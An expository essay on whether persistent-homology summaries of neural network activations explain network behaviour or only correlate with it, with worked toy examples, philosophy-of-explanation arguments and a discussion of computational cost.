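# Do persistence summaries of neural network activations explain behaviour or only correlate with it?

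## How activations become a persistence diagram

Persistent homology is a method from topology for describing the shape of a set of points. It records how clusters merge, and how holes open and close, as one joins points that are further and further apart. Since the late 2010s researchers have applied it to artificial neural networks, taking the points from activations, the values that a network's internal units produce while it runs. Some of the resulting numbers track how well the network performs. Corneanu, Madadi and colleagues (2020), in *Computing the Testing Error without a Testing Set*, used two of them to estimate the generalisation gap of image-recognition networks, which is training accuracy minus test accuracy, and hypothesised that the gap is a function of a network's inner workings. Ballester, Arnal Clemente and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting the generalization gap in neural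 networks using topological data analysis*, claimed that such numbers "accurately predict and partially explain" it. Even if these numbers track a network's accuracy, whether the shape of its activations explains that accuracy is a separate question.

### From neurons to distances

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each made of neurons. Each neuron multiplies the values from the previous layer by its weights, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum. The result is the neuron's activation on that input.

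Researchers define a neuron in different ways. Corneanu and colleagues studied convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image. They treated each filter as one neuron and took its mean output. In *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models*, Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2025) defined a neuron as one coordinate of the vector that a layer holds for each token (a word or part of a word).

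Run the network on a fixed set of inputs and write down what one neuron produced on each. That list is the neuron's activation vector. The Pearson correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, then measures how closely the lists of two neurons follow a straight-line relation. Suppose that one neuron gives 0, 1, 2, 3 on four images and another gives 6, 4, 2, 0 (invented numbers). Their correlation is −1, and anyone who knows the first value can compute the second. For this reason Ballester and colleagues ignore the sign and define the correlation distance between neurons u and v as

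d(u, v) = 1 − |corr(u, v)|.

The two neurons just described lie at distance 0, and two uncorrelated neurons lie at distance 1. If a neuron gives the same value on every input, its correlation with other neurons is undefined, so the analyst drops it.

The functional graph, also called an activation graph, has a vertex for every neuron and an edge between every pair, labelled with the distance between them. Two neurons share an edge even if they are many layers apart and no weight connects them. *Structural Graph Probing of Vision-Language Models* (2026) builds a similar graph inside each layer of models that process images and text together, and calls it a view of correlation "rather than a literal wiring diagram". The term "neural topology" can also mislead. Zheng and colleagues use it for the matrix of correlations itself, which they feed to a trained predictor without computing any homology.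 Their results concern correlations between neurons and are not direct evidence about loops.

The correlation distance is also not strictly a distance, because the path between two neurons can be shorter through a third. If neurons A and C are uncorrelated with equal variance and B is their sum, then d(A, C) is 1, but d(A, B) and d(B, C) are each about 0.29. Ballester and colleagues point out that this does not harm the method. The transformed quantity √(1 − corr²) obeys the triangle inequality and ranks pairs of neurons in the same order. Its values are different, however, so two studies can compare values only if they used the same formula.

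### Neurons as points, inputs as points

Activations can be arranged in a table with one row for each neuron and one column for each input. Treating the rows as points gives a neuron point cloud, in which each neuron is located by its values on many inputs. Treating the columns as points gives an input point cloud, in which each input or token is located by its values on many neurons. The two clouds can have different shapes, so a finding about one does not automatically apply to the other.

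The two studies of the generalisation gap use neuron point clouds, while several recent studies of language models use input point clouds. In *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology*, Malhotra, Ambadkar and colleagues (2026) ran 750 prompts through each model and recorded its internal state at the last token of each prompt, which gave 750 points for every layer they examined. *TIPS* (2026) builds a point cloud from a single question, with one point for each token. In *TopoSteer*, Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues (2026) pair contrasting prompts, and each point is the difference between a layer's states on the two prompts in a pair.

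A loop is a pattern of similarity among neurons or inputs, depending on the kind of point cloud, and not a circuit that signals travel around. In a neuron point cloud, it is a ring of neurons in which each correlates strongly with its neighbours and less strongly with those across the ring. Ballester and colleagues interpret this as a group of neurons that have learned similar features, with larger differences between non-neighbours. In an input point cloud, a loop is a ring of inputs. Photographs of an object turned through a full circle might produce one if the network represents each view much like the next and the front quite unlike the back.

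Experiments on input point clouds have given conflicting results about whether topological complexity falls towards a network's output. *Topological Data Analysis for Neural Network Analysis* (Ballester, Casacuberta and Escalera, 2023) describes 2020 experiments in which Naitzat and colleagues followed the inputs of one class through the layers of small classifiers. The Betti numbers (counts of clusters and holes) fell towards the output. Wheeler and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2021 and found that complexity rose on average in the last layers of seven-layer networks with narrowing layers. The two groups used different distances and different summaries of the diagrams, which may explain some of the conflict.

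### The filtration, on four neurons in a ring

The procedure is the same for both kinds of point cloud. For a chosen threshold r, an edge joins every two points whose distance is at most r. Every three points that are all joined to one another form a filled triangle, every four form a solid tetrahedron, and so on in higher dimensions. The result is the Vietoris–Rips complex at r. As r rises, the complex gains pieces and never loses any, and this growing sequence of complexes is the Vietoris–Rips filtration.

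At each threshold, the Betti number β₀ is the number of connected components, β₁ is the number of independent loops that no triangles fill, and β₂ is the number of enclosed cavities. H0 is the part of the homology that records components, and H1 is the part that records loops. Most of the studies here stop at H1 because the computation required grows steeply with dimension.

In an invented example, four neurons A, B, C and D form a ring. Neighbours (A and B, B and C, C and D, D and A) correlate at 0.6, and opposite pairs (A and C, B and D) at 0.3. Real activation vectors could produce these correlations because none of the correlation matrix's eigenvalues (2.5, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.1) is negative. The distances are 0.4 between neighbours and 0.7 between opposites.

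| Threshold r | Edges | Filled triangles | β₀ | β₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to below 0.4 | none | none | 4 | 0 |
| 0.4 to below 0.7 | AB, BC, CD, DA | none | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 and above | all six | all four | 1 | 0 |

Below 0.4 the neurons are four separate components. At 0.4 the four sides of the ring appear. Three of them connect the neurons, and the fourth closes a loop. No triangle can fill the loop yet, because every triangle needs a diagonal. At 0.7 both diagonals appear, and the triangles ABC and ACD fill the loop, because they share the edge AC and their remaining edges are AB, BC, CD and DA. The loop is now the boundary of a filled surface, so it no longer counts as a hole. The solid tetrahedron appears at the same threshold, so no cavity ever forms.

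A persistence diagram stores this history as points (b, d), where b is the threshold at which a feature appears (its birth) and d is the threshold at which it disappears (its death). A d without brackets after it always means a death. For the ring, H0 has the point (0, 0.4) three times, plus one component that never disappears, which analysts usually leave out. H1 has the single point (0.4, 0.7). In general, n distinct points give n − 1 finite deaths in H0, but n does not fix the number of loops.

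The order in which edges enter determines whether the ring's loop appears. Corneanu and colleagues print a distance formula that is the correlation itself, without the subtraction from one. Taken literally, it would join the least correlated neurons first. Opposite pairs in the ring would connect at 0.3 and neighbours at 0.6, so the diagonals would already be in place before the sides entered, and the loop would never form. Their prose describes the other order, with highly correlated nodes connected, which is presumably what they meant. Anyone trying to reproduce a persistence result should first check how the code computes this distance.

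### Summaries of a diagram

Diagrams from two networks can have different numbers of points, which makes them hard to use in a regression. Analysts therefore reduce each diagram to a persistence summary, which is a number or a short vector. Ballester and colleagues tried several summaries. The common ones are easy to compute for the ring.

| Summary | How to compute it | H0 of the ring | H1 of the ring |
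|---|---|---|---|
| Average birth | mean of b | 0 | 0.4 |
| Average death | mean of d | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Standard deviation of deaths | spread of d | 0 | 0 |
| Average lifetime | mean of d − b | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Average midlife | mean of (b + d)/2 | 0.2 | 0.55 |
| Persistence entropy | −Σ p log₂ p | 1.58 | 0 |

In the last row, p is the lifetime of a point divided by the sum of all lifetimes in the diagram. Entropy is high when many features have similar lifetimes and zero when there is only one feature. It does not change if every lifetime doubles, so unlike the averages, it does not measure overall scale.

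Several of these summaries are redundant in H0. Every component is born at 0, so the average lifetime equals the average death, and the average midlife is half of it. Including all three in a regression therefore adds no information beyond the average death. The summaries are less redundant in H1, because loops appear at different thresholds.

Every summary also loses information. For example, two loops with lifetimes of 0.1 and 0.5 have the same average lifetime as two loops with lifetimes of 0.3 each. Malhotra and colleagues keep more of the diagram's information by using 41 features, including counts, entropies and moments of the births, deaths and lifetimes.

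Long-lived features are usually treated as structure and short-lived ones as noise. This is a working assumption, which *HOLE* (2025) follows in applying persistent homology to the activations of networks as they run. Ballester and colleagues found that the summaries that did best in their experiments used the position and spread of all the points, and that those favouring the longest lifetimes did worse. They concluded that the short-lived points carried information about the generalisation gap.

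### Why the deaths in H0 form a minimum spanning tree

The H0 part of a diagram can be described without topology, because its deaths are exactly the edge weights of the minimum spanning tree. This tree is the set of edges with the smallest total weight that connects all the points without forming a loop.

Kruskal's algorithm finds a minimum spanning tree by sorting the edges from shortest to longest and going through them in turn. It accepts an edge if the two endpoints are not yet connected and rejects it otherwise. The Vietoris–Rips filtration adds the same edges in the same order. An edge that links two separate components merges them, which is a death in H0, while an edge whose endpoints are already connected leaves the components unchanged. So an edge causes a death exactly when Kruskal's algorithm accepts it. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) proves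 this by induction on the edges, with a fixed rule for breaking ties, and obtains n − 1 accepted edges for n points.

The ring's four sides are tied at length 0.4, and any three of them form a minimum spanning tree, so there are four such trees. Each has the weights 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4, so the diagram is the same whichever tree the algorithm returns. However, which pairs of neurons "caused" the deaths depends on the tie-breaking rule.

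*Persistence landscape velocity* (2026) notes that the same values are the merge heights of single-linkage clustering, a long-established way of grouping data in which two clusters join at the distance between their closest members. Some papers index the filtration by the radius of a ball around each point instead of by the distance between points. *Chromatic Topological Data Analysis* (2024) explains that each death value is then half the length of its edge, so it needs doubling before it is compared with distance-based values.

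In a functional graph of four neurons, H0 retains three numbers from six pairwise correlations. With 3,000 neurons, it retains 2,999 numbers from 4,498,500 correlations. These numbers all come from the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the neurons with the smallest total distance. Raising the correlation of the opposite pairs in the ring from 0.3 to 0.5 leaves H0 unchanged, but shrinks the loop in H1 from (0.4, 0.7) to (0.4, 0.5).

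Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge the equivalence. They score a layer by the sum of its H0 lifetimes, which they compute directly as the length of a minimum spanning tree. If a claim that "topology" matters rests on H0 alone, it is a claim about how tightly the points cluster and should be judged as one.

### Describing, predicting, explaining

Researchers make three kinds of claim with these numbers. The weakest is that a diagram describes the activations. For example, one can calculate from the inputs, the distance and the choice of neurons that four neurons form a loop from 0.4 to 0.7, and this can be true however the network behaves. Most of what Malhotra and colleagues report is of this kind. They fine-tuned four language models on human preference data and found that the diagrams changed most early in training. In three of the models, the share of harmful prompts the model refused stayed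 near 2 to 3 per cent throughout. The models' next-word probabilities did shift, so their behaviour changed in some ways, but the shape of the activations could change a good deal without visibly affecting the behaviour the training data concerned.

A second claim is that a summary predicts behaviour. Corneanu and colleagues fitted the equation

estimated gap = c₁λ + c₂μ + c₃,

where λ is the average lifetime, μ the average midlife, and the three constants come from networks whose gap the analyst already knows. The test of such an equation is its error on networks that played no part in the fitting. It can pass that test even if the diagram has no influence on the gap, provided that some third property, such as the depth of the network, moves both.

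The claim that the shape explains the behaviour is stronger than either. Ballester and colleagues argue for it in the case of H0. They reason that a high average death means weak correlations between neurons, and that weakly correlated neurons have learned more features that are not simple copies of one another. On their account, more such features give the network greater expressive power, which should lead to a smaller gap. The first step is almost arithmetic, given the spanning tree, but it concerns only the correlations on the tree. The later steps are hypotheses about learning, and the last is far from obvious, since a more expressive network can also fit noise in its training data. Ballester and colleagues call the pattern a "plausible indication" of expressive power.

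Two networks can have the same persistence diagram but very different accuracy. If the connections into an accurate image classifier's "cat" and "dog" output neurons are swapped, the network labels cats as dogs and dogs as cats. The set of activation vectors stays the same, with two of them now attached to different neurons. The functional graph has the same distances under different labels, so the persistence diagram and every summary of it are unchanged. The shape of the activations therefore does not determine accuracy by itself, and anyone who uses it to explain accuracy has to say what else about the network is held constant.

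## What a summary must show to count as an explanation

In *Topological explanations of deep neural networks*, Rabiza (2026) uses an example from the philosopher Wesley Salmon to show that even a strong and stable correlation can explain nothing. A barometer's reading usually falls before a storm, but it does not explain the storm. Falling air pressure causes both, so pushing the needle down by hand would not bring rain.

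A barometer predicts storms because air pressure affects both its reading and the weather. A persistence summary could likewise predict a network's behaviour because the network's depth affects both. Testing more networks would make the prediction more reliable, but it would not show that the summary explains the behaviour.

### Association, intervention and mechanism

A claim that one thing explains another can be held to three standards of increasing strength. The weakest is association, which requires only that two quantities vary together. Counterfactual dependence requires that one quantity would have been different if the other had been different. The most direct way to show this is to intervene by changing one quantity and observing the other. The strongest standard, mechanism, requires identifying the parts of a system, what each part does, and how they work together to produce the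 behaviour. A mechanistic explanation of a storm, for example, would describe how moist air rises, cools and condenses.

In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) apply a similar ranking to research on the internals of language models. They use the "causal ladder" of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which has three rungs. The lowest rung is association. The middle rung is the effect of an intervention, usually averaged over many inputs. The top rung, which they call counterfactual, is what the model would have done on a particular input if its activations had been different.

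Their running example is refusal. If the activations in one layer predict whether a model will refuse a request, researchers may say that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not that the layer computes it. If replacing those activations changes how often the model refuses, researchers may say that intervening there changes refusal under the tested conditions. They may not say they have found *the* refusal mechanism, since other routes through the network might also produce refusals. If they could establish that a certain change would have made the model refuse one particular harmful prompt, the finding would hold for that forward pass (one run of the network on one input), but not necessarily for others.

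The same ladder fits a persistence summary if each case is a whole network instead of a prompt.

| Rung | Question | What a positive answer supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do networks with a higher average death have smaller gaps? | Estimating the gap from activations | Whether changing the average death would change the gap |
| Intervention | Does altering networks to raise their average death shrink the gap, on average? | This alteration shrinks the gap in networks like those tested | Whether the average death made the difference, or something else that the alteration changed |
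| Counterfactual | Would this network have had a smaller gap with a higher average death? | A claim about this network | Whether other networks behave in the same way |

Authors often word their findings too strongly for their evidence. In a pilot study of 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims with the methods behind them, and found that readers could take roughly half of the claims to assert more than the method supports. They blame the field's unsettled vocabulary more than its findings. Their coding assigns each verb a fixed strength, so even a loose use of "encodes" counts as a strong claim. "Explain" is at least as ambiguous, because statisticians say that one variable explains the variance in another when it only predicts it.

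### Kostić's four conditions

The philosopher Daniel Kostić has proposed a test for explanations that cite the shape of a network instead of its working parts. According to Kostić (2022), in *Topological Explanations*, the fact that a is F explains topologically why b is G when four conditions hold:

- **T1.** a is F, and F is a topological property.
- **T2.** b is G, and G is an empirical property.
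- **T3.** If a had been F′ and not F, b would have been G′ and not G.
- **T4.** Citing a's being F answers the question of why b is G.

The objects a and b are often the same. In Kostić's example, an infection spreads quickly because the population is a small-world network, with tight local clusters and enough long-range contacts that any two people are only a few steps apart. If the same people had formed a regular network, in which everyone meets only near neighbours, the infection would have spread more slowly. Kostić holds that this counterfactual, T3, is what makes the account explanatory. T4 ties the account to a question, which can be about properties on the same level, such as the structure of the whole population and the overall rate of spread, or across levels, such as one person's number of contacts and the overall rate.

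Suppose a neural network's functional graph has an average H0 death of 0.4 and the network's generalisation gap is 5 percentage points (invented numbers). The gap is an empirical property, so T2 holds. It is less clear that T1 holds, because in mathematics a topological property survives any continuous stretching, whereas the average death doubles if every distance doubles. Kostić uses "topological" more broadly, for quantities that graph theory assigns to a network, and one of his examples is the average strength of the correlations between nodes. The average death is topological in this sense, but so is a plain average of the correlations. An explanation can therefore count as topological in his sense without involving clusters or loops.

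The claim then depends on whether a different average death would have gone with a different gap (T3). Rabiza regards intervention as the ideal evidence but accepts other kinds where nobody can intervene. These include simulations, separate studies that reach the same finding, well-founded reasoning about how the system works, and proofs that the outcome could not have been otherwise.

Intervening on a persistence summary is difficult. Rabiza points out that topological properties emerge from many parts at once, so any attempt to change one will also change others. The instruction "raise the average death to 0.5" is also incomplete, because many different sets of activations have that average. Two researchers could follow it and get opposite effects on accuracy. A usable version of T3 must therefore specify how the change in the summary comes about.

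### A classifier that cannot succeed

One small example needs no experiment. In *Neural Networks, Manifolds, and Topology*, Olah (2014) considers points on a line in two classes. Class A runs from −1/3 to 1/3, and class B covers the two outer stretches, from −1 to −2/3 and from 2/3 to 1. Suppose every hidden layer (a layer between input and output) has a single unit, which multiplies its input by a weight, adds a constant and applies a steadily increasing function such as the sigmoid or tanh.

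The unit's output therefore either rises or falls along the whole line, so A's values stay between those of the two parts of B. The final decision is a single cut-off, which cannot separate A from B. Adding more one-unit layers does not help, because each one preserves or reverses the order of the points.

A layer with two units can separate the classes easily. One unit can switch on above −1/2 and the other above 1/2. Then only the first is on for A, while both are off or both are on for B. Subtracting the second unit's output from the first's gives about 1 on A and about 0 on B, so a cut-off at one half separates the classes.

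Olah's two-dimensional version shows where topology enters. Class A is now a disc of radius 1/3, and class B is a ring around it, between radii 2/3 and 1. He proves that a network cannot classify every point correctly unless some layer has at least three units, however many layers it has. Suppose that no layer has more than two. There are then two possibilities for each layer:

1. The layer's weight matrix is invertible. The layer then stretches and bends the plane without cutting or folding it, so the ring still encloses the disc. A straight line with the whole ring on one side has everything inside the ring on that side too, so no line separates the classes.
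2. The matrix is not invertible. The layer then flattens the plane in some direction. Since the ring encloses the disc, flattening puts some points of A exactly on top of points of B, and no later layer can tell them apart.

A third unit adds a dimension. The network can lift the disc out of the ring, and a flat surface then passes between them.

Rabiza fits the one-dimensional version to Kostić's schema. The network has one hidden unit (T1), and it fails to classify the data (T2). With two or more units it would succeed (T3), so the number of units is the answer to why it fails (T4). The one-unit network fails whatever its weights, so T3 can be proved.

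Rabiza's version needs some corrections. Extra units make success possible but do not guarantee it, since training may still end with bad weights. Rabiza also generalises from the example to the rule that n-dimensional datasets need n + 1 hidden units, which is too broad because a straight line can separate two well-spaced clusters in the plane with no hidden layer. The result holds for arrangements such as one class surrounding the other, and the topology that explains it is in this arrangement as much as in the network.

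The proof also shows only that Olah's two-unit network could not classify the disc and ring perfectly. The network still reached 80 per cent accuracy, and the proof does not explain why it scored 80 and not 90. The argument does not apply to the widely used ReLU function, which replaces every negative number with zero and so cannot be undone. *Low-dimensional topology of deep neural networks* (2026) gives a related proof for ReLU networks with three units in each layer, using two interlocked rings in three-dimensional space. These networks preserve the linking number, which counts how many times one closed curve winds through another. The number is 1 for the interlocked rings and would have to be 0 for a flat surface to separate them, so no such network can separate them at any depth.

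No comparable proof links persistence summaries to accuracy. Accuracy cannot be derived from the persistence diagram alone, because swapping an accurate classifier's "cat" and "dog" outputs changes its accuracy but not the diagram. A proof would need further premises, for instance about how the network was trained.

### What Rabiza concludes about the published cases

Rabiza examines what supports T3 in a series of studies that apply topology to neural networks. The best experimental support comes from networks that take a graph as their input, such as a map of who knows whom. CF-GNNExplainer (Lucic et al., 2022) searches for the smallest set of links whose deletion changes the network's prediction, and confirms the effect by running the network again. This is evidence that the prediction depends on those links, but researchers can delete them because the graph is an input. The edges of a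 functional graph are correlations between neurons, so researchers can't delete one without changing the neurons.

In some cases the dependence is real but trivial. Üçer and colleagues (2022) built a classifier that turns a table of data into a graph and labels each new item by its similarity to items already in the graph. Changing the similarity must change the label because the designers made that the rule. Rabiza does not count this as a topological explanation, since nothing about the graph itself requires one label over another.

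Most of the remaining evidence is correlational. Elhamdadi and colleagues (2022) computed persistence diagrams from the positions of facial landmarks and found that the diagrams varied systematically with the emotion on the face. Persistent homology responds to changes in geometry, which Rabiza sees as partial support for a counterfactual. But this shows only that a different face would have a different diagram, not that the emotion classifier's answer depends on the diagram.

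Rabiza is stricter with Spannaus and colleagues (2024), who grouped a classifier's predictions into a graph of overlapping clusters. Newsgroup posts about atheism and religion were scattered over the graph, and the classifier often confused them. Rabiza argues that the graph summarises the classifier's behaviour but does not constrain it, so drawing tighter clusters would not improve the classifier.

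Stier and Granitzer (2019) built 10,000 networks from random graphs and found that some graph measures correlated with accuracy at recognising handwritten digits. One was the variance in eccentricity, which is a node's distance from the node furthest from it. Rabiza accepts this as an explanation because short paths help training signals travel, while long paths allow more elaborate processing. This reasoning is sensible, but it could have been used to explain almost any result. The networks also ranged from 50 to 500 nodes, so size could have affected both eccentricity variance and accuracy, and an argument about path lengths does not by itself rule that out.

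Rabiza also considers the work of Corneanu and colleagues on the generalisation gap correlational. He thinks a real dependence is plausible, partly because other research links topology to generalisation and partly because engineers could use the summaries to decide when to stop training. The second reason is weak, because a measure that only correlates with an outcome can still guide decisions, as a barometer helps a sailor decide when to return to port. He gives more credit to Gabrielsson and Carlsson (2019), who altered the filters of image networks and measured the effect on accuracy.

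He concludes that most of these studies offer "candidate explanations". They make a dependence plausible and clarify what evidence would establish it, but they do not yet explain in the strict sense. This is a fair description of the literature, but the category is wide. It includes a study with a controlled manipulation and studies with little more than a correlation, so a reader needs to know which kind of evidence supports a given claim.

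### Does shape explain anything without a mechanism?

Even a summary that met all four conditions would not satisfy every philosopher. Some think topology can explain by itself, while others think it explains only as part of a mechanism.

Philippe Huneman gave an early statement of the independent view. On his account, as Kostić presents it, a mathematical fact can constrain a system regardless of what causes operate in it. For example, small-world networks stay stable when they lose nodes at random. If an ecosystem is a small-world network of species, it will therefore stay stable when species die out at random, regardless of which species eat which. Olah's classifier fits this pattern well, since the result holds for all possible weights.

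Kostić agrees that topology can explain independently of mechanisms but rejects part of Huneman's account. That account seems to require asking what would happen if the theorem about small-world networks were false, and it is unclear what that question means. Kostić instead asks what would happen if a particular ecosystem were not a small-world network, which ecologists can investigate. He also notes that many topological explanations involve no mathematical necessity. Mechanisms can still be relevant, and Huneman (2018), in *Diversifying the picture of explanations in biological sciences*, examines how scientists combine them with topology, for example where topology constrains what a mechanism can do.

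William Bechtel and others reply that a network's topology is the organisation of its mechanism, described very abstractly. *Models and Mechanisms in Network Neuroscience* (Zednik, 2018) similarly argues that network models can contribute to mechanistic explanations, using research on how a worm steers and on the brain networks involved in schizophrenia. Kostić answers that if organisation can explain while everything else about the mechanism stays fixed, then the topology itself explains. He and Kareem Khalifa set out conditions for a network model to count as mechanistic. Its nodes must stand for the mechanism's parts and activities, and its edges for interactions between them. The model must also specify how their organisation produces the phenomenon, which must be at a higher level than the parts.

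A functional graph fails this test. Its nodes are real parts of the network, but its edges are correlations, and two neurons can correlate strongly without either influencing the other. An input point cloud is further from passing, because its points are not parts of the network. A model that fails the test must still satisfy T1 to T4 to count as a topological explanation.

Carl Craver's objection applies most directly to activations. In *The Explanatory Power of Network Models* (2016), he argues that whether a network model explains depends on what one wants to explain, how the model applies to the system and which relations count as explanatory. According to Kostić, his target is a kind of brain model whose edges are correlations between signals from different regions. Craver compares these correlations to barometer readings. They are evidence about the brain's anatomy, not the working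 parts that produce its behaviour. In the abstract of a talk, *Ontic Basis of Network Explanation*, he says that philosophers who find non-causal explanations in network models generally misunderstand what the models do.

Kostić concedes that most correlation networks are evidence rather than explanations. He defends an exception for epilepsy, where the likelihood of a seizure varies with the average strength of correlation across the brain. If seizures depend on that average while the anatomical connections stay fixed, he argues, then excessive synchronisation explains them. But the fact that the two vary together is only an association, so it doesn't establish that seizures depend on the average.

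The case for treating a functional graph as an explanation is also harder to make for an artificial network. In the brain, correlations between regions can change while the anatomical connections that researchers measure stay the same. In an artificial network in ordinary use, the weights and inputs determine every activation, and so every correlation. For a fixed set of inputs, the functional graph cannot change unless the weights do. One could still argue that the graph identifies what matters among millions of weights, but not that it varies independently of them.

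Craver and Mark Povich raise a further problem about direction. If small-world networks are stable, we can infer that a small-world ecosystem will be stable. We can also infer that an unstable ecosystem is not a small-world network, but its instability does not explain its structure. A good theory of explanation should count the first inference as an explanation but not the second, and Craver and Povich think it can do so only by appealing to causes or something like them.

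Kostić and Khalifa (2021), in *The Directionality of Topological Explanations*, reply that the line does not need that backing. In their view, a reversed explanation fails if it no longer cites a topological property, if its counterfactual is false, or if it no longer answers the question. For persistence summaries, only the counterfactual test helps much. One can fit an equation to predict the gap from the average death, or the average death from the gap. The second equation is not a topological explanation, because the gap is not a topological property, but that gives no reason to believe that the first is an explanation of any kind.

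A reader can judge a claim about activations and leave much of this dispute open, because a study that reports only a correlation meets neither Kostić's requirement nor Craver's. Kostić requires a counterfactual dependence, and Craver requires at least that the model capture more than correlations.

### A diagram needs many runs, an answer needs one

One argument against causal readings does not depend on any theory of explanation. A network produces each answer in a single forward pass, from its weights and the input. A persistence diagram over a dataset summarises hundreds or thousands of passes. No single pass contains the diagram, so it cannot be a cause of the answer.

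Two neurons are enough to show this. The earlier pair gave 0, 1, 2, 3 and 6, 4, 2, 0 on four images, so their correlation was −1 and their distance was 0. If we add a fifth image, on which they give 4 and 8 (all these numbers are invented), the correlation becomes 0 and the distance rises to 1. The functional graph has changed as much as it can for this pair, but the network's answers on the first four images have not changed. With only one image, the correlation would be undefined.

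The argument also applies to input point clouds with one point per prompt, such as those of Malhotra and colleagues. It is weaker against *TIPS*, which builds a cloud from the tokens of a single question, because all of those points exist within one run and language models combine information from different tokens. But the model still does not compute a persistence diagram, and showing that its answer depends on the cloud's shape requires finding the steps in the computation that are sensitive to that shape.

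A researcher can intervene on activations or weights in a way that changes the diagram, but the edited activations determine what happens in each pass, and the diagram records the result. This matters for counterfactual questions, the top rung of the ladder that Joshi and colleagues use. We can ask of a single pass whether the model would have refused the prompt if its activations had been different. If we ask instead whether it would have refused if the diagram had been different, there is no definite answer until someone specifies how the activations on that prompt would have changed.

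The argument leaves open whether a diagram helps to explain the generalisation gap. The gap is the difference between two accuracies, each a proportion over many inputs, so a property of many passes may well help to explain it. Kostić's epidemic example is similar. Each patient caught the disease from a particular contact, not from the population's small-world structure, but that structure can still explain why the disease spread so fast. A defender of topological explanation can thus grant that the diagram causes none of the network's answers and still hold that the gap depends on it.

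The comparison with epidemics is limited because correlations between neurons do not transmit anything, whereas contacts between people transmit infection, which is why rearranging them would change the rate of spread. Some other account has to connect the correlations to errors on new images. The generalisation gap also depends on inputs outside the training set, but an analyst who wants to do without test data computes the diagram from training inputs alone. Because adding one image can change the diagram without changing the network, the explanation cannot depend on the particular images the analyst chose. It must be based on a shape that other samples of the same kind of input would also reveal.

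## How computing cost limits the networks that can be studied

To explain a network's behaviour by the shape of its activations, an analyst would ideally compute the persistence diagram from all the neurons. This is often practical for H0, which tracks connected components, but the computation for H1, which tracks loops, grows so fast with the number of neurons that the analyst has to leave something out in a large network. The analyst may skip the loops, drop most of the neurons, ignore the weaker correlations, or use something other than neurons as the points, and each choice rules out certain explanations.

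### Where the cost comes from

The computation starts with the distances between all n(n − 1)/2 pairs of points in a cloud of n points, and each distance requires a pass through two activation vectors. Computing H1 also requires triangles, because a loop ends when triangles fill it, and n points form n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 of them. The last step uses a large table called the boundary matrix to find which triangle ends which loop.

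For H1, this matrix has a row for every edge and a column for every triangle, and each column marks the triangle's three sides. The software takes the columns in the order their triangles enter the filtration and finds the latest edge in each. If an earlier column has the same latest edge, the software adds that column to the current one, and edges in both cancel. It repeats this until the column is empty or has a latest edge that no earlier column shares. In the second case, a loop is born when that edge enters the filtration and dies when the column's triangle enters.

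In the earlier ring of four neurons, the edges AB, BC, CD and DA enter at 0.4, and AC and BD enter at 0.7.

| Triangle | Sides | Column after reduction | Latest edge | Point in H1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | AB, BC, AC | unchanged | AC | (0.7, 0.7) |
| ACD | CD, DA, AC | AB, BC, CD, DA | DA | (0.4, 0.7) |
| ABD | AB, DA, BD | unchanged | BD | (0.7, 0.7) |
| BCD | BC, CD, BD | empty | none | none |

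The points at (0.7, 0.7) have zero lifetime, so the software drops them. The remaining point represents the ring's loop, and its reduced column lists the ring's four sides.

Bauer (2019), in *Ripser*, gives the standard bound on this work. The number of steps for one column is at most proportional to the square of the gap, in filtration order, between the birth and the death. If the complex has N simplices (points, edges, triangles and their higher-dimensional counterparts), no gap exceeds N, so N columns take at most on the order of N³ steps. Since n points form about n³/6 triangles, the worst case for H1 grows with the ninth power of n.

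For 3,000 neurons, N³ is about 9 × 10²⁸. At a billion steps a second, that many steps would take roughly three trillion years. Real computations finish far sooner because, as Bauer notes, most of the gaps are small. The counts of pairs and triangles are a better guide than N³ to what is feasible.

| Points | Pairs | Triangles | Storage for the distances, at 4 bytes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | 12,720 | 669,920 | 51 kB |
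| 3,000 | 4,498,500 | 4.5 × 10⁹ | 18 MB |
| 14,336 | 1.0 × 10⁸ | 4.9 × 10¹¹ | 411 MB |
| 458,752 | 1.1 × 10¹¹ | 1.6 × 10¹⁶ | 421 GB |

The last two rows are a worked example based on a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models. It has 32 layers, each with 14,336 feed-forward units, the neurons in the part of a layer that processes each token separately. One layer has about a hundred times as many triangles as a cloud of 3,000 neurons, and the whole network has 3.6 million times as many.

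Computing H0 doesn't require the triangles. Its deaths are the edge weights of the minimum spanning tree, so the software only has to sort the pairs and go through them once. Zhang, Xiao and Wang (2020), in *GPU-Accelerated Computation of Vietoris-Rips Persistence Barcodes*, report that going through the sorted pairs takes time nearly proportional to their number, and that no known algorithm does as well in higher dimensions.

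H0 can be computed even for all 458,752 neurons in the example. With 1,000 inputs, calculating the distances between neurons takes about 10¹⁴ multiplications, which a modern graphics processor (GPU) can handle, and some spanning-tree algorithms recompute distances as needed instead of storing them all. An analyst who computes only H0 can therefore include the whole network, but learns only how tightly its neurons cluster.

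### What better software saves

Bauer's program, Ripser, saves most of the work by never storing the boundary matrix. It uses a transposed version with one column for each edge instead of each triangle, and it skips columns whose results follow from earlier steps. For H1 on 3,000 neurons, this reduces the number of columns from 4.5 billion to 4,495,501, one for each edge outside the spanning tree. In Bauer's example, a computation up to H2 on 192 points, the number falls from 56 million to 1.2 million.

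Most of the remaining columns need no additions. In the ring, AC is the latest side of ABC, and ABC is the earliest triangle that contains AC, so the software can pair them directly. In a benchmark with 2,000 points, about 1.39 million edges and triangles were paired, and all but 576 of the pairs were of this kind. Those 576 were exactly the loops with a lifetime above zero.

Bauer timed the program on a desktop computer with 32 GB of memory.

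| Points | Highest dimension | Distance cut-off | Time | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | H1 | none | 2.4 s | 97 MB |
| 512 | H2 | none | 5.5 s | 518 MB |
| 50 | H7 | none | 3.7 s | 201 MB |
| 50,000 | H2 | 0.15 | 117 s | 8.0 GB |

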